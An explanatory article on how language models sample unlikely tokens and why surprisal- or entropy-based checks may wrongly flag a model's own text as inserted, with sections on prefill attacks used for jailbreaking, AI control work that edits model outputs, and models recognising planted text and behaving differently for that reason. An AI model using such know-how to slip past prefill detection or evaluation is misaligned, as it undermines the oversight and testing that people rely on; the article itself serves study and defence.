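# When a language model's own unlikely tokens look like someone else's text

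## How a model writes by chance and then reads its own words

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write their replies by picking one piece at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating the process. Because the pick is random, a reply will occasionally contain a word that the model had given a low probability.

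People can also insert words into a model's reply, often words the model would have been unlikely to choose. A model, or a program that monitors one, may therefore treat improbable text as a sign that someone tampered with the reply. This is a false positive if the model wrote the improbable text itself. How often that happens depends partly on probability and partly on how particular models judge their own text.

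### One token at a time

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates the writing loop with the words "So long and thanks for". Its example model gives *all* a probability of 0.44 of coming next, *the* 0.33, *your* 0.15 and *that* 0.08. To choose, the software generates a random number between 0 and 1. Each word can be assigned a part of that range as wide as its probability, so that a number below 0.44 gives *all*, one between 0.44 and 0.77 gives *the*, one between 0.77 and 0.92 gives *your*, and anything higher gives *that*.

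Say the number is 0.30. The software adds *all* to the text, and the network, now reading "So long and thanks for all", computes fresh probabilities: 0.77 for *the*, 0.17 for *your*, 0.04 for *our* and 0.02 for *of*. In the textbook the next word is *the*. On about one run in fifty it would be *of*, and the model would have to carry on from "So long and thanks for all of". Nothing has malfunctioned on that run. A probability of 0.02 means that the word should turn up about one time in fifty, and a model that never wrote it would not be following its own probabilities. (Developers can reshape the probabilities before the draw, or skip the draw and always take the likeliest word.)

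The units are tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens correspond fairly closely to words, but in Jurafsky and Martin's example the German word *Energieinhalt* is split into three tokens. A self-sampled token is one that the model itself produced by such a draw.

Sampling happens after the network finishes its computation, and only the sampled token goes back in. A blogger writing as kindgracekind points out that the network's layers receive no information from the sampling step. The context contains neither the random number nor any record that the token was unlikely.

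At each position, the network can also draw on its internal states from earlier positions, which may hold traces of the word it was about to predict. In kindgracekind's example, the model has written "You're absolutely" and is about to predict *right* when someone inserts *wrong*. A later layer could then have access to both the trace of *right* and the actual *wrong*, but the mismatch wouldn't show whether someone had inserted the word or the model had sampled it by chance. Given the same preceding context and next token, the network performs the same computation in both cases.

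### Text that someone else put there

A chat reaches the model as one long text divided into turns, each labeled with its speaker. OpenAI (2024), in the May 2024 version of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, noted that the application always sets this label and the model does not generate it. The label "assistant" therefore shows where the application put the text, but not who wrote it. The application also commonly stores the conversation and resends the earlier messages with each new request, so whoever runs it can write text into the assistant's turn. Such text is called a prefill, and it appears in the same place as text the model sampled.

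Developers have had ordinary reasons for doing this. An older guide, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommends opening the reply with a curly brace so that Claude goes straight to structured data, or with a character's name so that it stays in a role. In the guide's code example, a user asks for Claude's favourite colour, and the developer begins the answer by saying that Claude has no favourite, but that if it had to pick, it would be green "because". Claude continues from that word, so it has to give reasons for a choice the developer made.

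Researchers prefill for other purposes. They may want to know whether a model will carry on with harmful behaviour once it is under way, and the quickest way to find out is to write the beginning for it. Work on AI control, which looks for safe ways to use a model that nobody fully trusts, also relies on editing or replacing the model's outputs. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, work with three places of insertion:

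- the model's private reasoning, where they plant a passage that breaks off mid-sentence;
- the answer itself, where they supply roughly the first 25 words;
- an earlier turn, where they fabricate a complete reply and have the user ask for a final answer.

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) uses a still finer intervention. While the model is writing, Cetoli's software replaces each *the* with an unrelated word, such as *scarf*, and feeds that word back into the context.

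Text the model didn't write can also end up in an assistant turn without anyone meaning to test or trick the model. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* documentation for developers allows for another provider's model taking a turn in a conversation with Claude. An Anthropic help page with the same title describes rewriting earlier turns as legitimate, for instance when an application condenses a long history to save space.

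Some providers restrict the most direct route, which is to prefill the assistant's message. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), a request with a prefill can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message* says that OpenAI does not allow such continuation either. Support varies by model, so LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* shows developers how to check whether a given model accepts a prefill, using a DeepSeek model as the example. Whoever runs a model with public weights controls every token it reads.

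On its newest models, Anthropic also checks whether anything before a block of Claude's reasoning has changed since Claude produced it. This is meant to stop outsiders from extracting the reasoning to train other models. A developer can choose to have the affected reasoning removed so that the edited conversation goes through. The check doesn't need probabilities, because the service can test whether the conversation still matches the one that produced the reasoning. A model or checker that has only a transcript must judge from the text, and the obvious thing to look at is how probable that text is.

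### Surprisal and entropy

Small probabilities are awkward to compare directly, since 0.01 and 0.0001 both look like "almost nothing". Surprisal spreads them out. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave the token, which Cetoli writes as

$$s_t = -\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. The unit is the nat. A token of probability 0.5 carries 0.69 nats, and one of probability 0.001 carries 6.9. A token that was certain carries zero, as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) explains in its introduction to the measure. Each tenfold drop in probability adds about 2.3 nats.

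Surprisals also add where probabilities multiply, which makes them convenient for whole passages. If the 0.001 token follows the 0.5 token, the pair has a probability of 0.0005 and a surprisal of 7.6 nats.

Entropy describes the whole distribution at a position, before any token has come out of it. It is the average surprisal of a token drawn from that distribution. The formula, in the form that G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, use, is

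$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

with the sum running over every token $v$ in the vocabulary and the logarithm again a natural one. The textbook example shows how it works. After "So long and thanks for", the four candidates carry 0.82, 1.11, 1.90 and 2.53 nats. Weighting each figure by the word's own probability gives an entropy of 1.21 nats. One word later the model is more confident and the entropy falls to 0.71. The stray *of*, at 3.9 nats, has more than five times the average surprisal for its position.

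Entropy is the average surprisal of the next token, so low entropy makes high-surprisal tokens rare but doesn't limit how high their surprisal can be. If two possible tokens each have probability 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats, and whichever token is drawn has that same surprisal. If the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001, the entropy falls to about 0.008 nats, but the less likely token has a surprisal of 6.9 nats and should appear about once in a thousand draws.

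### Disowning whatever looks too unlikely

The simplest surprisal cue is a fixed threshold. Any token whose surprisal exceeds it is disowned, meaning judged not to have been written by the model. A threshold of 6.9 nats disowns every token the model gave less than one chance in a thousand. A checker that can read the model's probabilities needs only to compute the surprisal of each token in the assistant's turn and mark those above the threshold. A model judging its own earlier turn has no list of surprisals to consult, though it might do something comparable internally.

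Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, argues that to tell its own words from planted ones, a model must estimate how likely it was to produce them in that context. Lindsey describes two ways to do this. The model could work out from the text alone what it would have written, or it could refer back to its internal representation of what it had been about to write. It could also combine the two. Either way, a word that fits the prediction badly is evidence that the model didn't write it.

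The rule works well on crude insertions. Suppose a model gives *scarf* a one-in-a-million chance at a position where *the* belongs. *Scarf* then carries 13.8 nats, twice the threshold above. The rule can miss subtler insertions. An inserted curly brace, for example, may be what the model would have written anyway. kindgracekind notes that where the model spreads its probability over many tokens, an injected token may match the distribution as well as the token that was actually drawn.

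The cue works only if unlikely text tends to be inserted. The intuition supports the converse, that inserted text tends to be unlikely, and the first claim does not follow from it unless we know how much unlikely text the model produces by itself.

### What each mistake costs

Text in an assistant turn is either the model's own or inserted, and the model or checker can judge it to be either one, which gives four possible outcomes.

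| | Owned | Disowned |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine text | Correct: the model stands by what it wrote | False positive: the model rejects its own work |
| Inserted text | Miss: planted words pass as the model's own | Correct detection |

The false positive rate is the share of the model's own text that the cue wrongly flags as someone else's, and the detection rate is the share of inserted texts that it correctly flags. A false positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts single tokens or whole turns, since a turn may contain hundreds of tokens and one flagged token can be enough to flag the whole turn.

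False positives do the most harm when a model works through a long task on its own and depends on its earlier turns. Suppose a coding agent samples an unlikely but sound first step for its plan. If it later mistakes the plan for someone else's, it may replace it with a worse one. Or suppose the agent samples an unlikely command that deletes the wrong file. If it later attributes that command to someone else, it will deny responsibility for its own mistake and may send its user looking for an intruder who does not exist. An outside checker that makes the same error raises false alarms that someone has to investigate.

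A model that fails to notice planted text can be steered by it. Lindsey describes prefilling as a common tactic for jailbreaking, or getting around a model's safety training, in which a user writes the opening of the reply to make the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. A model that treats everything in its turn as its own writing will take the planted opening as its own decision. It will also take a planted premise or preference, such as a liking for the colour green, as its own.

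A low threshold may be right in settings where wrongly rejecting a sentence does less harm than obeying an attacker. But lowering the threshold can only add to the false positives, and how much to trust a model's claim that it didn't write a turn also depends on how rare insertions are.

Even correct detection can be unwelcome. The developer who typed the curly brace wants Claude to continue from it without comment. The problem is more serious for researchers, because a model that recognises a planted beginning may behave well for that reason alone, and they then learn little about what it would do after a beginning of its own. Wang and colleagues therefore measure detection and resistance separately. They define detection as whether the model correctly identifies the tampering when asked. Resistance is whether its continuation turns away from the planted text, whether or not it mentions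 where that text came from.

Disowning a sentence also differs from finding fault with it. A model can call a sentence in its own turn mistaken, or notice that a word is out of place, and still treat the sentence as its own. Cetoli uses one label for replies that remark on the odd word and a stricter one for replies that state that somebody substituted it. A model that relies on surprisal as a cue misses this distinction, because it infers from a word's oddness that someone else wrote it. Inserted tokens are often unlikely, but chance sometimes produces unlikely tokens too.

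## How often a model samples a token it found unlikely

A model will almost never sample any particular improbable token, but at some positions hundreds of tokens in its vocabulary are improbable, and the chance that it samples one of them can be quite high. That chance depends on how the model spreads its probability across tokens and on the sampling settings.

### Adding up the long shots

Suppose a model is writing a story and has to name a dog, and every candidate name is a single token. It gives *Max* a probability of 0.9 and gives each of a hundred other names, including *Biscuit*, a probability of 0.001. The model will choose Biscuit in only about one story in a thousand, but it will choose some name other than Max in about one in ten, and each of those names has a surprisal of 6.9 nats.

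In general, the chance that a draw produces a token with probability at most $\varepsilon$ is

$$R(\varepsilon) = \sum_{v:\, p_v \le \varepsilon} p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$ and the sum runs over every token at or below the cutoff. The probabilities simply add, because a draw can produce only one token. If a surprisal cue disowns every token at or below $\varepsilon$, then $R(\varepsilon)$ is its false positive rate per token at that position.

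A checker that attributes tokens with a probability of one in a thousand or less to someone else can be wrong about the model's own text much more often than one time in a thousand. With the dog's name, it is wrong one time in ten, because a hundred possible tokens each have a probability of one in a thousand.

Vocabulary size limits this rate. In a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, those with probability at or below $\varepsilon$ have a total probability of at most $V\varepsilon$. With 100,000 tokens, this limit is useless at a cutoff of 0.001. At one in a million, or 13.8 nats, it is still 10%. At 20 nats it is about one draw in 5,000. So a genuine draw will hardly ever produce a token with high enough surprisal, but that surprisal is far higher than one might expect.

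Entropy sets a second ceiling. Suppose a fraction $R$ of draws carry at least $s$ nats. Those draws alone contribute at least $R \times s$ to the average surprisal, and the average surprisal is the entropy $H$, so

$$R \le \frac{H}{s}$$

For the dog's name, the entropy is 0.79 nats, so the ceiling on how often the model samples a token with a surprisal of at least 6.9 nats is about 11%, close to the true rate of 10%. The true rate can also be far below the ceiling. An even choice between two names has nearly the same entropy, 0.69 nats, but neither name is surprising.

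### Right about its own draws

Entropy is the average surprisal of a draw, and for the dog's name most of it comes from the rare names. They make up only a tenth of the draws but contribute 0.69 of the 0.79 nats, almost nine tenths. No single draw has a surprisal of 0.79 nats, because that figure is an average over a long run of tokens that includes occasional spikes.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, rely on the same relationship for whole texts. Over the course of a sampled text, the average surprisal of the tokens approaches the average entropy of the positions they came from. In their test on replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with public weights, the gap between the two averages vanished as the replies grew longer.

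This works because the software draws each token using the model's own probabilities. If a model gives *Sydney* a probability of 0.9 as the capital of Australia, the software will draw *Sydney* nine times in ten on average, even though the answer is wrong. At every position, each token's probability is the rate at which the software will draw it, as long as the software doesn't alter the distribution first.

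A model samples unlikely tokens at a rate equal to the total probability it gives them, however good its knowledge of the world. If a model gives each of a hundred sensible names a probability of 0.001, it will write one of them a tenth of the time, whether it is an excellent model or a poor one. More knowledge may make a model more confident, which lowers that total and therefore the rate.

An outside checker may not see the whole distribution. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that OpenAI and DeepSeek show developers only the 20 likeliest tokens at each position. Its method combines the rest into a single "other" token, and it describes the resulting entropy as probably a slight underestimate. The underestimate is substantial when there is a long tail of rare tokens. For the dog's name, the service would show *Max* and 19 of the rare names, and treating the other 81 as one token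 would cut the calculated entropy from 0.79 nats to 0.43.

### Temperature

Software often changes the probabilities before it draws. The most common setting is temperature, written $T$, which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$q_v = \frac{p_v^{1/T}}{\sum_u p_u^{1/T}}$$

At temperature $T = 1$, the software samples from the model's original probabilities. Lowering $T$ below 1 makes likely tokens more probable and unlikely ones less probable. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most likely token approaches 1. Raising $T$ above 1 flattens the distribution, so unlikely tokens are sampled more often.

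Temperature has a large effect on how often the model samples rare tokens. The hundred rare names together make up 10% of draws at $T = 1$, but only about 0.6% at $T = 0.7$. At $T = 1.5$ they make up 52%, so the model samples a rare name more often than the name it gave a probability of 0.9. Each rare name is still sampled only about 0.5% of the time at that temperature.

A low temperature suppresses rare tokens both directly, in each draw, and indirectly, through the text that earlier draws leave in the context. G. and Lindsey had the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, which has not been trained as a chat assistant, continue passages of web text at several temperatures. At $T = 1$, the entropy of its predictions stayed roughly level as the text grew. At lower temperatures it fell, because the context filled up with unsurprising tokens and the model became more confident about what came next.

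High temperatures do most harm where a model has good reason to be confident. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave a reasoning model one temperature at its most uncertain positions and another everywhere else, then tested it on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Raising the temperature at the uncertain positions gave substantially better scores than raising it at the others, where a higher temperature could make the model write nonsense. The calculation for the dog's name suggests that this is because, where only one continuation makes sense, a high temperature shifts probability from it to tokens that don't.

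### Top-k, nucleus and min-p sampling

Other settings remove the least likely tokens altogether. The software picks a set $K$ of tokens to keep, gives everything else a probability of zero, and rescales the rest:

$$q_v = \frac{p_v}{\sum_{u \in K} p_u} \quad \text{for } v \text{ in } K$$

The methods differ in how they choose which tokens to keep. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, adds tokens from most to least likely until their probabilities total at least $p$. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is above some fraction of the top token's. If that fraction is 0.05 and the top token has probability 0.9, a token needs a probability above 0.045 to be kept.

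*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2020) introduced nucleus sampling to improve the quality of generated text. A language model's distribution has a long tail of tokens that are each very improbable but together probable enough to turn up regularly, and when one does, the text can go off course. This combined probability also causes trouble for a surprisal cue, because a model's own text will regularly include tokens it assigned low probability.

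For the dog's name, the settings compare as follows. The last three rows use $T = 1$.

| Setting | Names that can appear | Share of draws that give a rare name |
|---|---|---|
| $T = 1$, nothing removed | 101 | 10% |
| $T = 0.7$, nothing removed | 101 | 0.6% |
| $T = 1.5$, nothing removed | 101 | 52% |
| Nucleus, $p = 0.95$ | 51 | 5.3% |
| Top-k, $k = 40$ | 40 | 4.2% |
| Min-p, fraction 0.05 | 1 | 0% |

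The nucleus keeps *Max* and fifty rare names, whose probabilities add up to exactly 0.95 (0.9 + 50 × 0.001). It removes the other fifty, but the rare names it keeps still appear in more than one draw in twenty. Top-k does slightly better here only because 40 is smaller than 51. Min-p removes all hundred rare names, since each is far below the 0.045 threshold. If the model had instead given a thousand names equal probability, min-p would have kept all of them and top-k would still have kept 40.

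How much these settings matter depends on the model. Yang and colleagues gave several models science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, first at $T = 0.6$ with a nucleus of 0.9 and then at $T = 1$ with no tokens removed. Llama-3-70B-Instruct fell only from 78.5% correct to 75.9%, while the base model Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to 37%. They suggest that chat training leaves a model with few plausible alternatives, so the settings have little to remove. That explanation fits the 70B model better than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is also chat-trained but lost 12.5 points.

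### Tokens that could not have been drawn

Checking whether the software removed a token before sampling is a much stronger test than measuring the token's surprisal. If a removed token appears in the assistant's turn, it must have come from something other than that sampling process.

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes how unlikely tokens can matter in billing. Many services charge by the token, and the same text can often be split in more than one way. A model might write *Damascus* as two tokens, *Dam* and *ascus*, and a dishonest provider could report four, *Da*, *ma*, *s* and *cus*, and charge double. A customer who could see the model's probabilities would find the four-token version very unlikely, but that alone is weak grounds for a complaint, because models do sometimes sample unlikely tokens. The customer has a strong case if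 the provider uses top-k or nucleus sampling and the reported tokens fall outside the permitted set, because the model could not have sampled them.

Passing the test proves much less, because anyone who inserts *Max* into the story passes easily. Artola Velasco and colleagues also built an algorithm that finds ways to split a text into more tokens while keeping every token within the permitted set, so someone careful could overcharge without failing the test.

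The test also depends on knowing the settings. Suppose the software removed nothing, but the checker assumes a nucleus of 0.95. It will treat fifty of the rare names as impossible, although the model will draw one of them 5% of the time. If the checker assumes top-k with $k = 40$, the error rate is 6.1%, and with a min-p fraction of 0.05 it is the full 10%. These false positives are worse than ordinary ones because the checker treats them as proof that the model didn't write the token.

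At $T = 1$, a checker that wrongly assumes nucleus sampling with $p = 0.95$ will reject at most 5% of genuine draws at any position, on average, because the tokens outside the nucleus have a total probability of at most 5%. Wrongly assuming top-k sampling has no such limit: if a thousand names were equally likely, a checker that assumed $k = 40$ would reject 96% of the names the model sampled.

The order in which the software applies the temperature and selects the nucleus also matters. With $T = 0.7$ and a nucleus of 0.95, applying the temperature first raises *Max* to 99.4%, so it fills the nucleus alone and no rare name can appear. If the software selects the nucleus first, fifty rare names remain, and the temperature then leaves them with 0.3% of draws. A checker that used the right settings in the wrong order would classify every one of those draws as impossible. At $T = 1.5$ the opposite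 mistake is much worse. A checker that assumed the temperature came second, when it actually came first, would reject 22% of genuine draws.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) built a working version of the test in *DiFR* to check that a provider really ran the model it advertises. Their checker reruns the model on the provider's text with the same settings and random numbers, and scores each token by how far it falls short of the one the checker would have drawn. A token outside the checker's permitted set scores infinity, so in theory one such token should be conclusive. However, they cap the score to limit the influence of rare outliers, and they judge tokens in batches because one token seldom provides enough evidence.

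Rounding is a likely source of such outliers. Computers add numbers in different orders depending on the hardware and the workload, and rounding makes the results differ slightly. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the model Qwen-3-235B answered the same input a thousand times, always taking its most likely token, and produced 80 different outputs. A token at the edge of the nucleus could be inside it on one machine and outside it on another.

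Sampling software can also fail to follow its own settings. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being sampled and went unnoticed for weeks. Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in its answers to English questions, or wrote code with obvious syntax errors. In the story, a fault like that would rule out *Max* and leave a rare name on every draw. Anyone who assumed the sampler was working would have had good reason to think someone had inserted the stray characters, though nobody had.

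A model reading its own earlier turn has less information than any of these checkers. It gets no record of the sampling step, so it can't know which tokens were impossible unless someone tells it the sampling settings.

### How uncertain models are on their own text

The dog's name has an entropy of 0.79 nats. For a modern chat model writing its own replies, that is unusually high. G. and Lindsey measured a median entropy of 0.02 nats for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on its own chat output, with nearly all positions below 1 nat. On ordinary web text, without the formatting of a chat, the median was 1.74. (The comparison changes both the author and the format, so the gap doesn't show how much either one matters.)

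The exponential of an entropy is an effective number of choices. A position with 1.74 nats of entropy is as uncertain as an even choice among 5.7 tokens, and one with 0.02 nats is as uncertain as a choice among 1.02. At $T = 1$, the entropy ceiling limits tokens with a surprisal of at least 6.9 nats to at most about 0.3% of draws at the half of positions where entropy is 0.02 nats or less. That is a low rate per token, but the chance of drawing at least one such token grows over a long reply. The median gives no such limit for the other half of positions.

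Yang and colleagues mainly measure the effective number of choices, averaged over a whole text. On MMLU questions, at $T = 0.6$ with a nucleus of 0.9, this average was 1.28 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 1.23 for a model of the same size trained to reason at length.

The figure is higher for creative writing. In one series of models that they tested on stories, at $T = 1$ with the same nucleus, it was 4.05 before chat training and about 2.17 after two stages of it. The second figure corresponds to 0.77 nats per token, so when a trained model writes fiction, the dog's name is about as surprising as its average token. A surprisal cue with a fixed threshold could therefore do well on exam answers and badly on stories by the same model.

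Computer code is mostly predictable, but how predictable depends on the language. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) had two models write small programs for graphics processors in six programming languages and formats. For one operation, mean entropy ranged from 0.05 to 0.24 nats per token. At those entropies, at most 0.8% and 3.5% of sampled tokens, respectively, can have a surprisal of 6.9 nats or more. Both models were less certain in TVM IR, a specialised format, than in the widely used CUDA on every operation tested. Treating unlikely tokens as a sign of someone else's text could therefore cause more false alarms when a coding assistant works in an obscure language.

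A model's uncertainty varies widely from token to token, which an average doesn't show. Wang, Yu and colleagues collected more than a million tokens of the long private reasoning that Qwen3-8B writes before it answers, using AIME problems at $T = 1$. Entropy was below 0.01 nats at 50.6% of positions and above 0.67 nats at the most uncertain 20%. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports the same pattern, with the least uncertain 60% of tokens adding almost nothing to the total uncertainty.

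At a position with entropy below 0.01 nats, tokens with a surprisal of 6.9 nats or more can make up at most about 0.14% of draws. At 0.67 nats of entropy, the limit is almost 10%. The actual share may be lower, since many uncertain positions may offer a few plausible tokens and no very unlikely ones. But if a reasoning trace contains many unlikely tokens, most of them must come from the uncertain minority of positions.

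### Where unlikely tokens turn up

In the reasoning traces that Wang, Yu and colleagues studied, the most uncertain positions tended to produce words that link steps of reasoning, such as *wait*, *however*, *thus* and *suppose*. The least uncertain positions tended to complete words, code fragments and mathematical expressions. They call the uncertain positions forks, because different choices there can send the reasoning in different directions. Further training with reinforcement learning did little to change which positions were most uncertain. In a larger model, about 87% of the most uncertain fifth were the same before and after.

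*Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), which also uses AIME problems but has its own method for choosing where to branch a solution, finds the forks elsewhere. Its most common forking tokens were variables, digits and operators. On one year's problems, 83% of the forks came during or right after a key step, for instance in the middle of an equation. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews the research and finds no consensus on whether high entropy marks a real choice of direction or only uncertainty.

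Part of the problem is that a single entropy figure combines several choices. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) separates them. The model chooses whether to continue with the content or write a connective or formatting, and it also chooses which content or connective to write. A position can have high entropy because *so*, *thus* and *hence* are all acceptable, even when the next step of the calculation is certain.

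Many uncertain positions seem to be harmless in this way. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens helped to plan the solution, and attributed most of the rest to variations in phrasing. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a position split between *company* and *company's*. When a model samples the less likely of two such words, the token has a high surprisal but the meaning hardly changes, so a cue that marks the token as someone else's text is responding to a choice of wording.

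However, the positions where a model is most uncertain are not always where it samples its least likely tokens. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the two at the start of training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. The 1% of tokens with the highest entropy were mostly routine, such as *sqrt*, *times* and line breaks. The 1% with the lowest probability often included *But*, *Wait*, *Perhaps* and *Alternatively*. So the tokens that a surprisal cue would first mark as someone else's included many where the model stopped to reconsider.

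That result makes the cue harder to use on reasoning, because a planted sentence that reverses the argument may well open with *But* or *Wait*, and so may a reversal the model generates itself. The frequency of such unlikely tokens also depends on how developers trained the model. Huang and colleagues found that, under a standard reinforcement learning method, *wait* and similar words gradually stopped being sampled at low probability and appeared mainly where the model already gave them a high probability.

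Unlikely tokens carry some evidence about authorship. In *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a separate model to score news-style texts and looked at the least probable 15% of tokens in each. At those positions, the AI-written tokens were about 9.7 times as probable as the human ones, compared with 1.4 times at the other positions. But because they define low probability relative to each text, even a text written entirely by a model has tokens in the least probable 15%.

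Most of the unlikely tokens discussed so far make sense in context, but a model can also sample tokens that don't. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), on a small reasoning model, describes brief bursts of "gibberish" in otherwise coherent reasoning. While counting underscores or matching brackets, the model would produce a Chinese or Ethiopic character, or a reserved placeholder from its vocabulary, and then continue almost as before.

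The developers looked at what else the model could have written at those points. Its first choice was usually a sensible continuation, most often *the*. Its top three tokens together had a median probability of 0.7, and much of the remaining 0.3 was spread across the tail. The developers concluded that the model had drawn one of a very large number of nearly impossible tokens. As with the dog's name, small probabilities add up, but here they are spread over many more options. If a hundred thousand tokens each have a probability of one in a million, the model will sample one of them one time in ten.

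The developers found these tokens with a rule, much like a surprisal cue, that flags rare vocabulary items whose log probability is at least 2 nats below what a uniform distribution over the vocabulary would give them. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that means a probability below about 1.4 in a million. The rule flagged 19.9% of responses in their worst test version of the model. Min-p sampling with a threshold of only $10^{-5}$ reduced this to 0.1%.

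ZAYA1-8B's sampler accidentally inserted unlikely tokens into the text, much as Cetoli's software does deliberately when it replaces *the* with *scarf*. A checker with a threshold of 13 nats would have wrongly classified the model's stray characters as someone else's text, with high confidence.

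## When genuine text is scored under changed conditions

The false positive rates so far assume that each token is judged using the same probabilities it was sampled from. In practice, an application stores the reply, may trim it or move it to another server, and later runs the text through a network again. If anything that affects the probabilities has changed in between, a token that was likely when the model wrote it can look unlikely when a model or checker reads it.

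Write $q$ for the distribution that produced a token and $p$ for the one that scores it. The average surprisal is then

$$\sum_v q_v \ln \frac{1}{p_v} = H(q) + \sum_v q_v \ln \frac{q_v}{p_v}$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy at the time of writing. The added sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree and positive otherwise, so a mismatch makes genuine text more surprising, on average, than the model's uncertainty at the time would explain.

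A mismatch also removes both upper bounds on the false positive rate. With a cutoff of $\varepsilon$, a surprisal cue now misclassifies as someone else's text a share of the model's own draws equal to the total $q_v$ of all tokens with $p_v \le \varepsilon$. That share can approach 100%, because $q$ may put nearly all its probability on a token that is very unlikely under $p$.

### Missing reasoning and changed instructions

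Many models reason privately before they answer, and an application may drop that reasoning from the history afterwards. Suppose the model writing the dog story first reasons that the owner is a baker and chooses *Biscuit*. With that reasoning in its context, it gives *Biscuit* a probability of 0.99 and *Max* 0.01, so the entropy is only 0.06 nats. If a checker then scores the story without the reasoning, the probability of *Biscuit* falls back to 0.001, and the average surprisal at that position rises to 6.8 nats. With a threshold of 6.9 nats, the checker attributes the name to someone else in 99% of stories, compared with 10% when the software drew the name from the same distribution that scored it.

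The size of the effect in real conversations depends on how much of the answer the reasoning had already determined. It is large when a reply gives the result of a long calculation, because the digits were nearly certain after the reasoning and are close to a guess without it. If the same number appears again later in the reply, the model can copy it, so most of the extra surprisal should fall on the first mention.

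Changing the system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation, has the same effect. Suppose the system prompt told the assistant to reply in Portuguese, and the developer later deletes that instruction. The first Portuguese word after an English question now looks unlikely, but the rest of the reply looks much less so, because the earlier words show which language it is in. Deleting an instruction that affects many parts of a reply, such as a list of products to recommend, could leave surprising tokens throughout. Summarizing a long conversation history can also make tokens surprising if the summary omits a detail that a later reply relied on.

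Karvonen and colleagues audited five companies that serve Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They sent each company the same 2,000 prompts, asked for the most likely token at each step, and scored the replies on their own copy of the model. Groq's replies stayed close to the reference, and Silicon Flow's diverged about as much as expected from the 8-bit version it advertises. Replies from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template (the fixed text and markers that software wraps around each turn) with an older system prompt. Karvonen and colleagues think this probably explains much of the gap, though they didn't separate it from other differences. They take a high divergence score as evidence of a different setup and draw no conclusion from it about the model's quality.

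### The same letters in different tokens

Applications usually store a reply as text. When they send the conversation back, the software splits that text into tokens again, and these may differ from the tokens the model sampled.

The model's probability of writing *Damascus* is the sum of the probabilities of every way to split the word into tokens. Suppose the usual split, *Dam* and *ascus*, has a probability of 0.30, and the split *Da*, *ma*, *s* and *cus* has a probability of 0.001. The usual split has a surprisal of 1.2 nats and the unusual one 6.9, though both produce the same text. Scoring any single split can only overstate how surprising the word was, because it leaves out the probability of the others.

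Re-encoding probably helps a genuine turn more often than it hurts. If the model samples the four-token version, the software will normally convert it to the common two-token version. But a genuine turn can look unlikely when the new split is one the model rarely uses. This can happen if a checker has the wrong tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, or if a reply runs out of room after *Dama* and the model has to resume with *scus*, a piece it would hardly ever have chosen. Karvonen and colleagues list alternative tokenizers among the harmless reasons for a provider's text to diverge, but they give no separate figure for them.

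### A tag that the viewer did not show

Storing a conversation can also add text to it. Wang and colleagues found that this happened in Inspect, the evaluation software they used to ask models whether earlier assistant turns were their own. When GPT-5.2 wrote a message, Inspect stored the identifier OpenAI's server had assigned it. When the researchers reloaded the conversation and sent it to another model, Inspect could append that identifier to the message as a tag labeled "content-internal", followed by a long run of encoded characters. The model received the tag as part of the assistant's turn, but a person could see it only in the raw request, not in Inspect's transcript viewer.

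In one transcript, an agent had sent an email for its user, and Claude Opus 4.5 answered that the earlier messages weren't its own. It cited the tag and said it would not put hidden tracking data into its replies.

Wang and colleagues then compared Claude's answers with the tags kept and with the tags removed:

| Transcripts | Tags removed | Tags kept |
|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 10% of 100 | 34% of 99 |
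| SWE-bench (software repair tasks) | 51% of 47 | 43% of 47 |
| Harmless agent tasks | 18% of 436 | 20% of 435 |

They label these figures "attribution rate" without defining it. It most likely means the share of "not me" answers, since they present the tags as something that inflates apparent awareness of inserted text. The jump on chat logs is much too large to be chance, but the drop on SWE-bench is only four transcripts and could easily be chance.

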